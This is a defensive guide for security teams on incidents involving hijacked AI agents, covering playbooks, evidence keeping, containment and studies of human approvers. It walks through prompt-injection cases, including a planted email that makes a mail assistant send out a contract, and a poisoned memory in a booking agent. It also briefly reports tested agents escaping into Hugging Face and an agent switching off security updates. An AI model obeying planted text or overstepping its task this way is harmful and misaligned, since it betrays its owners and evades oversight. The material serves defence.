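# Training security teams to handle attacks on AI agents: playbooks, lessons and teaching from real incidents

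## Attacks on AI agents and how security teams respond to incidents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and often memory, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. Companies and governments use agents to sort email, answer customers, approve purchases, and write and run code. To do this work, an agent reads material from outside the organisation and holds credentials for internal systems. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may therefore be able to make it act against its owner's interests without logging in. Security teams already train for stolen passwords and malicious software, and much of that training also applies to attacks on agents. Knowing how an agent works and how an organisation normally handles a security incident helps show which parts apply and which do not.

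### The parts of an agent

In ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK describe an agent as a language model joined to external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. Someone investigating an attack needs to know six parts:

- The model produces text, including the text that requests an action.
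- The instructions come from whoever builds or deploys the agent, and set out its role, goals and limits.
- The context is everything the model can process at a given moment: the instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has opened, and the results that tools have returned.
- Tools are the functions through which the agent acts, such as searching files, sending mail or running code. Traffic runs both ways, because whatever a tool returns enters the context.
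- Memory holds information from earlier steps. Some of it lasts for one session, and some persists in storage for later sessions.
- Credentials are the keys or tokens that prove the agent's identity to other systems. An agent may act with the permissions of the user who gave it the task, or under an identity of its own.

Larger systems add sub-agents, which take on part of a task and have tools and permissions of their own.

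### From planted text to harmful action

The central weakness of AI agents is that instructions and data arrive in their context as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which sentences the agent should obey. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, web page or document.

In a hypothetical attack, the target is an assistant that can read an employee's mail, search the company's files and send mail. The attacker sends the employee an ordinary-looking email about an invoice. Further down, the email contains instructions for the assistant to find a certain contract and send it to an outside address. Nothing happens until the next morning, when the employee asks for a summary of unread mail. The assistant opens the email, and the planted instructions enter its context along with the employee's request. If the model treats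 them as part of its task, it calls the file-search tool. The file store checks the assistant's credentials, finds them valid and returns the contract. The assistant then uses the mail tool to send the contract to the outside address. The employee gets an accurate summary and has no reason to report a problem.

The attacker needed an agent that read untrusted mail, could reach confidential files and could send messages out. If the agent had lacked any one of these abilities, the contract would not have leaked. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of this kind that were found in real products and given official vulnerability numbers, including EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

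### Other ways to attack an agent

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious entries in what an agent stores and reuses in later sessions, so the harm may come weeks after the planting. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a software-security non-profit, describes an attacker who keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free and later bookings go through without payment.

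In a tool compromise, the attacker tampers with a component the agent depends on, or publishes a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's. OWASP's catalogue lists tool misuse separately. In tool misuse, the tools work as designed, but the attacker manipulates the agent into calling them within its authorised permissions, as in the contract theft described above.

An attacker can also steal an agent's key or token and use it directly. This bypasses the agent, so the limits in its instructions and any filters on its conversations don't apply.

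It is unclear how often attacks on AI agents happen. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, found a large academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in live systems. They write that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable. But the studies they cite to support this are from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer organisations had agents in production, and their own chart shows incidents involving agents rising. The low count so far is therefore weak evidence of how common these attacks will be in the next few years.

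### How a security team handles an incident

Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security incident. It usually starts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and responds first. An organisation may staff its own SOC or hire one. Software gathers logs from across the organisation and filters them down to a number that people can read. An analyst picks up an alert, checks whether something has really happened, and estimates how serious and urgent it is. The analyst then closes the alert or passes it to incident handlers, who collect evidence, limit the damage, look for the cause and restore normal operations.

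*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of a widely used guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered SP 800-61r3. It distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. Telling them apart takes analysis, which is much of a SOC analyst's skill.

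The guide divides the work into six functions, which replace the four phases of the 2012 edition.

| Function | What the organisation does | Phase in the 2012 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy and policy, and decides who has authority | Preparation |
| Identify | Works out its risks, and gathers lessons for improvement | Preparation; post-incident activity |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place, such as access limits, backups and training | Preparation |
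| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Acts on a detected incident: sets priorities, investigates, contains | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restores affected systems and operations | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous, while incident response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. The older edition placed lessons at the end of a cycle, which worked when teams usually finished with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise teams to share many lessons as soon as they identify them.

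Containment, which falls under Respond, means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by disabling a tool or revoking a credential. Teams often have to choose between cutting the attacker off at once, which gets the business running again sooner, and watching for longer, which may show how far the intrusion reaches.

An organisation's response plan covers incidents of every kind. It sets out who leads, who may shut down a service, how to rank severity and whom to notify. A playbook is a step-by-step procedure for one type of incident. For a hijacked email account, the plan might specify who can authorise a lockout, and the analyst would follow the playbook to end the account's open sessions, reset its password and check it for new forwarding rules. No organisation can write detailed procedures for every possible situation, so Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with the most common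 types of incident.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) says that most security organisations have mature playbooks for ransomware, fraudulent business email and cloud account takeover, but very few have one for a prompt injection that has been working for three weeks. This is the impression of consultants at Deloitte Italy, not a count. The paper also cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of organisations expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, while 21% claimed a mature model for governing them.

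### What an experienced analyst may miss

Analysts learn to look for people exceeding their permissions, but a hijacked agent acts within its own. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the use of all the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged party to act for them.

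There may be no malware to find either. The harmful component can be a paragraph of plain language, which an attacker can rephrase endlessly, so software that matches known attack patterns catches only the less careful attempts. Meghnagi and colleagues describe an attacker who manipulates a customer-service chatbot into revealing another user's data. The theft appears in the network records as an ordinary successful request. The signs of the attack are in the meaning of the conversation, but many SOCs do not collect conversations.

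An analyst who finds a suspicious email can test it on a copy of the agent, but a failed attack in that test does not show that the email is harmless. Such tests are usually informative for ordinary malicious software. With an agent, the same malicious text may work in one session and fail in the next, because the model's output varies from run to run and because the surrounding context and the systems around the agent will have changed. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that investigators rely mainly on replay, which means reconstructing events from the logs. They also warn that a commercial model's safety measures may cause it to refuse to analyse the hostile text, so they recommend approving an alternative model in advance and running it in isolation.

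Replay depends on having an agent trace, the record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, and memory reads and writes. Much of this disappears unless someone has arranged to keep it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the manipulated context may exist only before or during a run. An analyst who copies the disk afterwards could find that it never held the text that manipulated the agent. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who poisons an agent's memory gradually could take longer than that. Keeping everything also creates problems, because traces are long, repetitive and full of personal data.

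Containment and repair are also harder with agents. Isolating an infected laptop inconveniences one person, but switching off an agent may stop a service that customers depend on. Most software flaws can eventually be patched, but in slides on responding to AI incidents, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cautions that fixing whatever let one prompt injection through does not necessarily prevent the next.

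### What stays the same

ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that AI agents are IT systems that run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. They say organisations should protect agents within their existing security frameworks, which means analysts can build on what they already know.

AI agents are subject to familiar security failures. Attackers steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them badly. Organisations also give agents wider permissions than they need, such as letting a calendar assistant see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. In the procurement example, the organisation reviewed the agent's access only once, at deployment. Missing logs hamper investigations of agents, as they do investigations of servers.

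Analysts already have much of the skill needed to handle an attack on an AI agent if they know how to revoke a token, trace what an account has touched and ask whether it needed that access. They probably lack the habit of asking what the agent had read just before it acted.

### Agents as targets, as weapons and as the source of trouble

People use "AI hacking" to describe three situations that call for different responses. One is an attack on an agent, in which an outsider or a malicious insider turns an organisation's own agent against it, as in the procurement case.

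Attackers also use AI agents to break into systems, including those of organisations that have no agents themselves. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, describes numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that attackers use the same techniques as before, but these tools make intrusions faster and more numerous. Playbooks for stolen accounts and exploited servers still apply, though security teams have less time to work through them.

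An agent can also overstep without being told to. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe how, in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), prompt injection falls outside this category because an adversary instructs the agent.

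In the first hour of an incident, it may be hard to tell malicious activity from unexpected outcomes. Mayer Brown lists this among the difficulties of investigating AI incidents. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent tasked with maximising uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. No attacker is involved, but an attacker who wanted those machines unpatched could plant an instruction with the same effect. The investigator has to search the trace for an instruction that neither the operator nor the user wrote. If there is one, someone probably attacked the agent. Finding none is only weak evidence against an attack unless the trace includes everything the agent read.

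## Deciding who needs to learn what

A training needs analysis compares what people must be able to do with what they can do now, and the training should cover the difference. For attacks on AI agents, the analysis starts with a list of the agents an organisation runs, because the harm an attacker can do depends on what each agent can read, reach and change. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* that training tied to a company's own business risks gets better results than generic programmes.

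### Listing the agents

Response teams often lack such a list. According to *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. When an attacker takes over one of these identities, the team can't tell what it can reach, how it normally behaves or how to revoke it. Saul recommends recording each identity's permissions, usual behaviour, business function and human owner, along with a revocation procedure that the team has tested. The advice is based on the experience of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, and Saul's slides give no figures.

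A training needs analysis requires a little more detail. For the mail assistant in the contract theft described earlier, an entry might read:

- **Owner:** the workplace IT manager, with a named deputy
- **Reads:** all incoming mail, including mail from strangers, and the company's files
- **Tools:** read mail, search files, send mail
- **Credentials:** one token per employee, with that employee's permissions
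- **Memory:** none between sessions
- **Human check:** the employee approves any message to an outside address
- **Records:** full traces, which the supplier deletes after 30 days
- **If it stops:** staff sort their own mail

The tasks follow from the entry. The assistant reads mail from strangers, so an analyst has to know how to find a planted instruction in a trace. It can send mail, so a responder has to know how to disable the mail-sending tool alone. The supplier keeps traces for 30 days, so someone has to know how to get them in time. The files include contracts, so legal staff need to know which clients the company would have to tell about a breach. The list would be much shorter for an agent that only summarises public web pages for one researcher.

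Completing the inventory may take a while. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) covers a report warning that non-human identities are outgrowing the systems meant to track them. Saul suggests starting with a single AI system. A sensible first choice is one that, like the mail assistant, reads untrusted content, can reach confidential data and can send information out.

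### Roles, tasks and tests

Each task needs a test that a second person can mark, such as whether an analyst found the planted sentence in a trace. It is harder to judge whether the analyst "understands prompt injection". The table gives a starting set, which an organisation should adapt to its own inventory.

| Role | Must be able to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SOC analyst | Find what an agent read before a suspicious action, and decide whether to escalate | Mark up six traces, two of which contain planted instructions. The analyst should find both and close the other four |
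| Incident responder | Save the trace and memory, disable one tool and revoke the agent's credentials | Do all of this on a test copy. A colleague then tries the old token and checks that the evidence survives |
| Engineer who runs the agent | List its tools, credentials and memory stores, say what depends on it, and restore a clean version | Remove a poisoned memory entry. The agent should then do its normal work without repeating the false information |
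| Legal and communications staff | Decide whom the organisation must notify while facts are missing, and draft a statement | Work from a one-page summary with gaps. An investigator strikes out every sentence that the evidence does not support |
| Executive | Decide whether to shut down an agent that customers rely on | Choose between costed options within an agreed time, then repeat the test with the deputy |
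| Employee who approves actions | Compare a request with the task they gave the agent, refuse it if they can't tell, and report it | Handle a mix of safe and unsafe requests during ordinary work. Count unsafe approvals and needless refusals |

In a small company, one person may fill several roles. If a supplier runs the agent, it takes over some of the engineer's tasks, and staff need to know whom to call and what the contract requires the supplier to hand over.

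The table includes executives and engineers because containing an attack can do more damage than the attack itself. Saul describes customers who improvise and find that shutting down an agent corrupts the systems that depend on it. He recommends working out in advance what the options are, how each would harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

The last row covers more people than it may seem to. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Pressing "approve" is a small part of this. Security staff supervise AI too. In a 2026 survey by the professional association ISC2, cited in NIST webinar slides (2026), 65% said they now spend more time deciding when to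 trust or act on AI recommendations.

### What readiness surveys add

Published surveys mostly measure how prepared security leaders feel. The most quoted one comes from Sygnia, a company that sells incident response. Its press release, *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack*, reports on more than 600 senior security decision-makers. According to Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey*, 99% had a formal response plan, and 73% said their organisation "would not be fully ready to execute under pressure" if a significant attack came tomorrow. This is milder than the headline's "unprepared", since a team can be less than fully ready and still competent. The question was also about cyberattacks in general, not attacks on AI agents.

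In Sygnia's survey, 90% of respondents expected coordination to break down during an incident. The survey also named limited involvement by top executives as an obstacle, according to CIO Dive. Both findings are reasons to test lawyers and executives as well as analysts. Kroll, which also sells response services, found in *Bridging the Cyber Resiliency Gap* that 99% of businesses had a plan, so having one is a poor guide to how well a company would cope.

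The evidence on agents specifically is limited and mixed. *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), from the security software vendor Splunk, found that 78% of 650 security chiefs had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. A March 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG and the research firm GLG found that most organisations had few AI-specific security controls, but only 70 people answered that question. Both findings could be right, since a company may have a team but few controls. An organisation will learn more from running the tests in the table on ten of its own staff than from these surveys.

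### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

Many organisations rely on an employee to stop an agent from doing something harmful, but most people in the studies so far would have failed to.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent's help, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs. Each person did three of nine tasks, all with an agent the researchers had compromised, for example by hiding an instruction in a CV. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Even counting "unsure" as noticing, only 8.6% noticed when they had seen just a general warning at the start. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Far fewer could say what the attack was (2.7%, the paper's headline figure).

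Technical knowledge did not help people notice attacks. Under the general warning, 6.8% of people with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. The paper gives conflicting group sizes (about 100 people per warning in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the finding that few people noticed an attack.

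Interrupting alerts helped most where the answer was easy to check. With a web-search agent, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the interrupting alert. With a mail agent, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

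In a smaller study, *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 participants from a European university reviewed README files (the instructions that come with software) containing injected malicious text. None flagged the malicious text in any of the 45 reviews. An employee approving an agent's action usually has less information, because the approval prompt shows the action but not the document that caused it.

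### Approval fatigue

People also stop reading prompts when there are too many. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had turned on automatic approval.

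The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. For its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

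Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because they were not protecting their own code. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, however, which suggests that people think about an agent's work when the decision is large enough to justify the effort.

The counts also show that tired reviewers add little. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Reviewers who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, though the experiment did not test this.

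### What to train and what to build

None of these studies tested people before and after training, so training might still help, but two of the results give reason to doubt that it would help much with noticing attacks. IT expertise made no difference in Li and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, probably because their attention slipped, since their knowledge had not changed.

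Awareness alone also seems to be a weak safeguard. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. Li and colleagues are more hopeful about letting people experience a simulated attack. Over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future, though this is only stated intent, from the minority who had already done well.

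Better approval prompts help more reliably. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions. Some requests looked harmless but completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending an auditor a file built from raw invoices when the user had allowed only totals. With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt also showed the user's original limits and a log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% when it linked those facts into one statement of the consequence. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% may be due to chance, and approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. In a separate test without human reviewers, software that blocked forbidden actions cut the harmful ones from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

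Asking employees to write their own permission rules may backfire. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. No attacker was involved. People who decided on each action separately let through 40.3% of the out-of-scope actions. Those who first set standing rules chose "ask me" for 81% of the out-of-scope actions, then approved two-thirds of those that came back for a decision. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

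An organisation should use technical controls to stop hidden instructions and handle large numbers of routine requests. It can limit the agent's tools, have the security team set firm prohibitions, and run low-risk work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, and notes that this is only safe if the sandbox is set up correctly. These controls will miss some attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

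Training is better suited to the work around those controls. Approvers can practise checking the few consequential requests that remain, and learn to stop the agent and report the problem without trying to diagnose it. Analysts and responders can practise finding evidence and cutting off access. Engineers need to learn to keep the records, because only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

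### Using the NIST frameworks

Organisations can base their training structure on SP 800-50r1, NIST's 2024 guide to cybersecurity and privacy learning programmes. It separates general awareness for all staff from role-based training for people with particular security duties. It places needs analysis before course design, and assessment after it.

The NICE framework, also from NIST, describes each role as a set of tasks and lists the knowledge and skills that each task requires. A company could take NICE's incident response role and add a task such as "contain an AI agent while preserving its trace". The knowledge would include where the agent's credentials are, and the skill would be revoking them and checking that they no longer work.

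The NICE Framework now covers AI security, but only in general terms. In version 2.1.0, NIST rewrote the description of its AI Security competency area and published the first list of knowledge and skills for it. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released on 28 April, added a work role for supply-chain risk but none for AI. NIST has described the competency area as a broad, basic set of knowledge and skills, and said that existing work roles may need AI-related tasks. For now, employers have to write most agent-specific tasks themselves.

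### Legal duties in the EU

Three EU laws require some training. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, softened this requirement. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among staff, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

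NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, applies through national laws. As adopted in 2022, it requires members of management bodies to take cybersecurity training, and lists staff training among the security measures organisations must have. DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance, is stricter: it requires all employees and senior managers to take security awareness and resilience training at a level that fits their jobs, and board members to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date.

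NIS2 and DORA predate the widespread use of AI agents, and neither specifies what staff should learn about agents. A general online course might satisfy Article 4 without teaching a company's responders how to revoke an agent's token. A regulator could use the role table, with dated test results, to see what the company has done, and the company could use it to see who still needs practice.

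## Writing a playbook for a compromised agent

A playbook sets out, before an incident, who acts first and who may stop a service that customers are using. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS, has published general advice and sample playbooks. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) gives a playbook six parts: incident type, detection, triage and severity, containment, eradication and recovery, and communication. A playbook for agents should also treat evidence capture and investigation as separate steps, because some ways of containing an agent erase the record of what the attacker did.

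Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and writes replies. It handles 40 tickets an hour. It keeps notes on customers and refund rules in a memory that carries over between tickets.

### Trigger, triage and severity

The trigger is what prompts an analyst to open the playbook, so it has to be visible before anyone knows there has been an attack. For the support agent, a good trigger is a card receiving refunds for orders that weren't charged to it. Other triggers are a customer's complaint about a strange reply, a warning from the model's supplier, or a filter flagging a suspicious email. CoSAI recommends logging the tools an agent calls and inspecting the arguments, which makes it possible to base triggers on the agent's actions. These triggers can catch attacks that text filters miss, because a thief who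 rewords the email to get past a filter still has to receive the money.

During triage, the analyst opens the trace of the suspicious refund and reads backwards from the tool call, looking for text meant to change the agent's rules. A refund request alone isn't evidence of an attack, because customers are allowed to ask this agent for refunds.

The playbook should let the analyst act without first proving that there was an attacker. A faulty agent that sends refunds to the wrong cards needs the same first response as a hijacked one, and investigators can determine the cause later.

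CoSAI suggests ranking incidents by how far they could spread, what regulators would require and how they affect customers, but gives no thresholds. A workable scale for the support agent would be:

- High: the agent has sent money or data to the wrong person, or planted text has reached its memory.
- Medium: the agent followed planted text, but this affected only its reply to the sender.
- Low: planted text entered the context and the agent ignored it.

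Planted text in memory gets a high rating even before the shop loses any money, because it can affect every later ticket. An incident with a low rating still needs some follow-up, because the same email may work next time.

The playbook also has to name the person who may stop the service. In CoSAI's sample chart of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and legal staff are consulted. Consulting them could take a long time at two in the morning, so the shop can agree with its lawyers in advance that the commander may switch off refunds without calling them.

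### Which evidence to keep

Pustozerova and colleagues listed 17 kinds of information that a report on a compromised agent may need. Security teams can also use the list to decide what information to keep. The table groups the items by what an investigator can learn from them.

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Messages between the agent and its users, and the model's reasoning text | What users asked for, and where the agent's behaviour changed |
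| Source and version of outside data, or a copy if it has no version number | Where the planted text came from |
| All data the agent read or changed, including memory | When a false entry appeared, and which later tasks used it |
| Tools available, and tools actually called, with arguments and responses | What the attacker could have done, and what the agent did |
| Actions on the operating system | Whether the agent ran code or changed files |
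| The agent's identity, its authentication tokens, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Autonomy by design, and autonomy in practice | Whether a person should have approved the action, and whether anyone did |
| Trust boundaries | Which sources the designers meant the agent to distrust |
| Sub-agents in the design, sub-agents actually used, their messages and the protocols that coordinate them | Whether one agent passed the attacker's instructions to another |

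Several items on the list cover both the design and the actual behaviour, and a difference between them may explain the incident. For example, the shop's documents might specify that a person approves every refund above $100, while the trace shows that someone turned on automatic approval in March.

Records of tool use help distinguish between causes that have the same visible effect. A refund may go to the wrong card because the tool malfunctioned, the agent gave it the wrong card number, an attacker tampered with the tool, or planted text misled the agent into misusing a working tool. Each cause needs a different repair.

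CoSAI also recommends keeping the model's raw output, which a rerun may not reproduce, and copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that rents its model can't copy the weights, so it should record the model's name, version and settings instead.

A hijacked agent may alter its own logs, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the context in tamper-proof form. At a minimum, the agent should have no permission to change or delete its trace. They also warn that clocks may disagree when several systems run in parallel. A responder should note each system's clock error before putting events in order. Saving an identifier for each token is also safer than saving the token itself, because an attacker could steal tokens from the evidence store.

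### The cost of keeping it

Pustozerova and colleagues say extensive logging has to be weighed against the storage and processing it requires, and against data minimisation, the legal principle of holding no more personal data than necessary. They give no figures and say nobody has yet studied these trade-offs in depth.

The support agent's traces would need little storage. At 40 tickets an hour around the clock, it produces 172,800 traces in 180 days, or about 35 gigabytes if a trace averages 200 kilobytes. A coding agent that logs a large context at every step could produce far more.

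Privacy is the bigger concern for the shop, because those traces contain names, addresses and complaints. The shop could delete the full text of most conversations after a few weeks but keep the records of tool calls and memory changes for longer. An investigator could still find out when a false memory entry appeared, though perhaps not the wording of the email that caused it. An incident should automatically suspend deletion.

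Incident reports can leak data too. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets an organisation with a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. They recommend that organisations separate the evidence they keep from what they disclose, and set different levels of detail for a public report, an attempt to reproduce the incident and a court case.

### Containing the agent

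CoSAI lists many ways to contain a compromised AI system but does not compare them. For an agent, the main choices are to stop it, disable one of its tools, revoke its credentials, or quarantine the data source or memory that holds the planted text.

| Action | What it stops | What it preserves | What it destroys or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Everything that agent does | Saved traces and stored memory | Ends the service and may erase the live context. Its credentials still work for anyone who has stolen them |
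| Disable one tool | One kind of action, such as refunds | The live session, the memory and the rest of the service | The agent can still do harm with its other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Any use of that key, by the agent or a thief | Saved traces and stored memory | Interrupts half-finished tasks, and breaks any other system that shares the key |
| Quarantine a source or memory | Further reading of the planted text | The planted text, if responders move it and don't delete it | Copies elsewhere still work, as does text already in an open session. The agent also loses any genuine information in the same place |

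Responders should copy evidence before any action that could erase it, which is why CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment. The options it lists for a system with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Either may remove the attacker's instructions and the only proof of when the attack began and which customers it affected.

If the shop applied that rule rigidly, the support agent would keep handling tickets while still compromised. It takes a new ticket every 90 seconds, so it would handle ten more if copying the evidence took 15 minutes. The shop can avoid this by starting with containment that erases nothing. It can block refunds at once, then copy the traces and memory, and only then restart the agent or clear its memory.

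A block on refunds has to be in the payment system or the tool itself. If an engineer only adds "do not issue refunds" to the agent's instructions, the model may still follow the attacker's. Responders should also check that revocation worked, because some systems keep accepting sessions that began before the key was revoked. They should try the old key and see it fail. If the agent uses sub-agents, someone has to confirm that they have stopped too.

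The first action depends on what the analyst knows. Disabling a tool makes sense when the harm clearly comes through that tool. If someone may have stolen a key, revoking it is urgent, because stopping the agent won't stop the thief from using it. If nobody can tell which tools the attacker is using, it's safer to stop the whole agent. Quarantining a source is enough only if the agent has done nothing harmful and no open session contains text from that source.

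Saul recommends setting these choices out as a decision tree that includes the cost of doing nothing. If the support agent is left running, the worst case is 40 refunds of $200 every hour, or $8,000 an hour. Stopping it would leave staff to handle those 40 tickets an hour by hand. With both outcomes written down, the person in charge can decide in a minute or two.

### Investigation, repair and recovery

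Investigators trace the harmful action back to the text that caused it, which shows how the attacker got in. They then trace everything else that text influenced to list the affected customers. Teams under pressure to reopen a service may be tempted to cut this second step short.

To remove the cause, the shop has to delete every copy of the email's text, including any in other mailboxes, in the agent's memory or in a summary the agent wrote for a colleague. It also has to fix the weakness that made the text dangerous. A payment system that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase would prevent this kind of theft however the email was worded.

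CoSAI advises trying to reproduce the attack after the repair, which takes more than one attempt. If the planted text still worked one time in ten, 20 attempts in a row would all fail about 12% of the time. A team therefore needs many trials if it relies on a change to the agent's instructions, and fewer if it relies on a hard limit in the payment system, which behaves the same way each time.

Recovery includes reversing what the agent did. Staff can correct a changed record, and a payment provider may be able to hold a refund that has not settled, but nobody can take back a customer's address once it has been emailed to a stranger. The playbook should list each of the agent's tools, with whether its actions can be reversed, how, and for how long. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with approval from management at the main stages and closer monitoring than usual.

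### Notification

Notification deadlines start early, so legal staff should hear about a serious incident within the first hour. The main US laws CoSAI lists are a federal law for critical infrastructure, separate rules for finance and health, and breach laws in all 50 states. For the EU, it lists NIS2, DORA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As adopted in 2016, the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. CoSAI advises getting a lawyer to work out which laws apply, and teams should do this while writing the playbook.

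Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on harm, so it may not apply if the team stops a hijacked agent before it causes any. The same event could still count as a data breach under the GDPR.

The playbook should include contact details for the suppliers of the model and tools, who may be able to warn other customers. CoSAI advises telling AI providers about weaknesses in their products and removing personal data from any report that leaves the organisation.

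### CoSAI's prompt-injection playbook

CoSAI includes six sample playbooks, and the one for prompt injection is the closest match for the support agent. It starts with software that scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. The playbook ends if the scan finds nothing; otherwise, the next step depends on where the matching text was.

| Where the scan finds the text | What the playbook does | What it leaves in place |
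|---|---|---|
| User input | Suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompts | Other sessions, the memory and all the tools |
| Web content | Checks the retrieved documents more strictly, ranks them again or removes content | The agent, which keeps running with all its tools |
| The agent's configuration | Takes the agent offline and starts a security review | The agent's credentials, which still work |

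All three branches then send an alert and the trace to the SOC, record the incident and end.

The playbook is weakest at the start. If a reworded email gets past the scan, the playbook ends before anyone has looked at anything. It also gives an analyst who has noticed a strange refund no place to begin. Elsewhere in the same document, CoSAI recommends monitoring tool calls and taking reports from staff and customers, which a team could use as better triggers.

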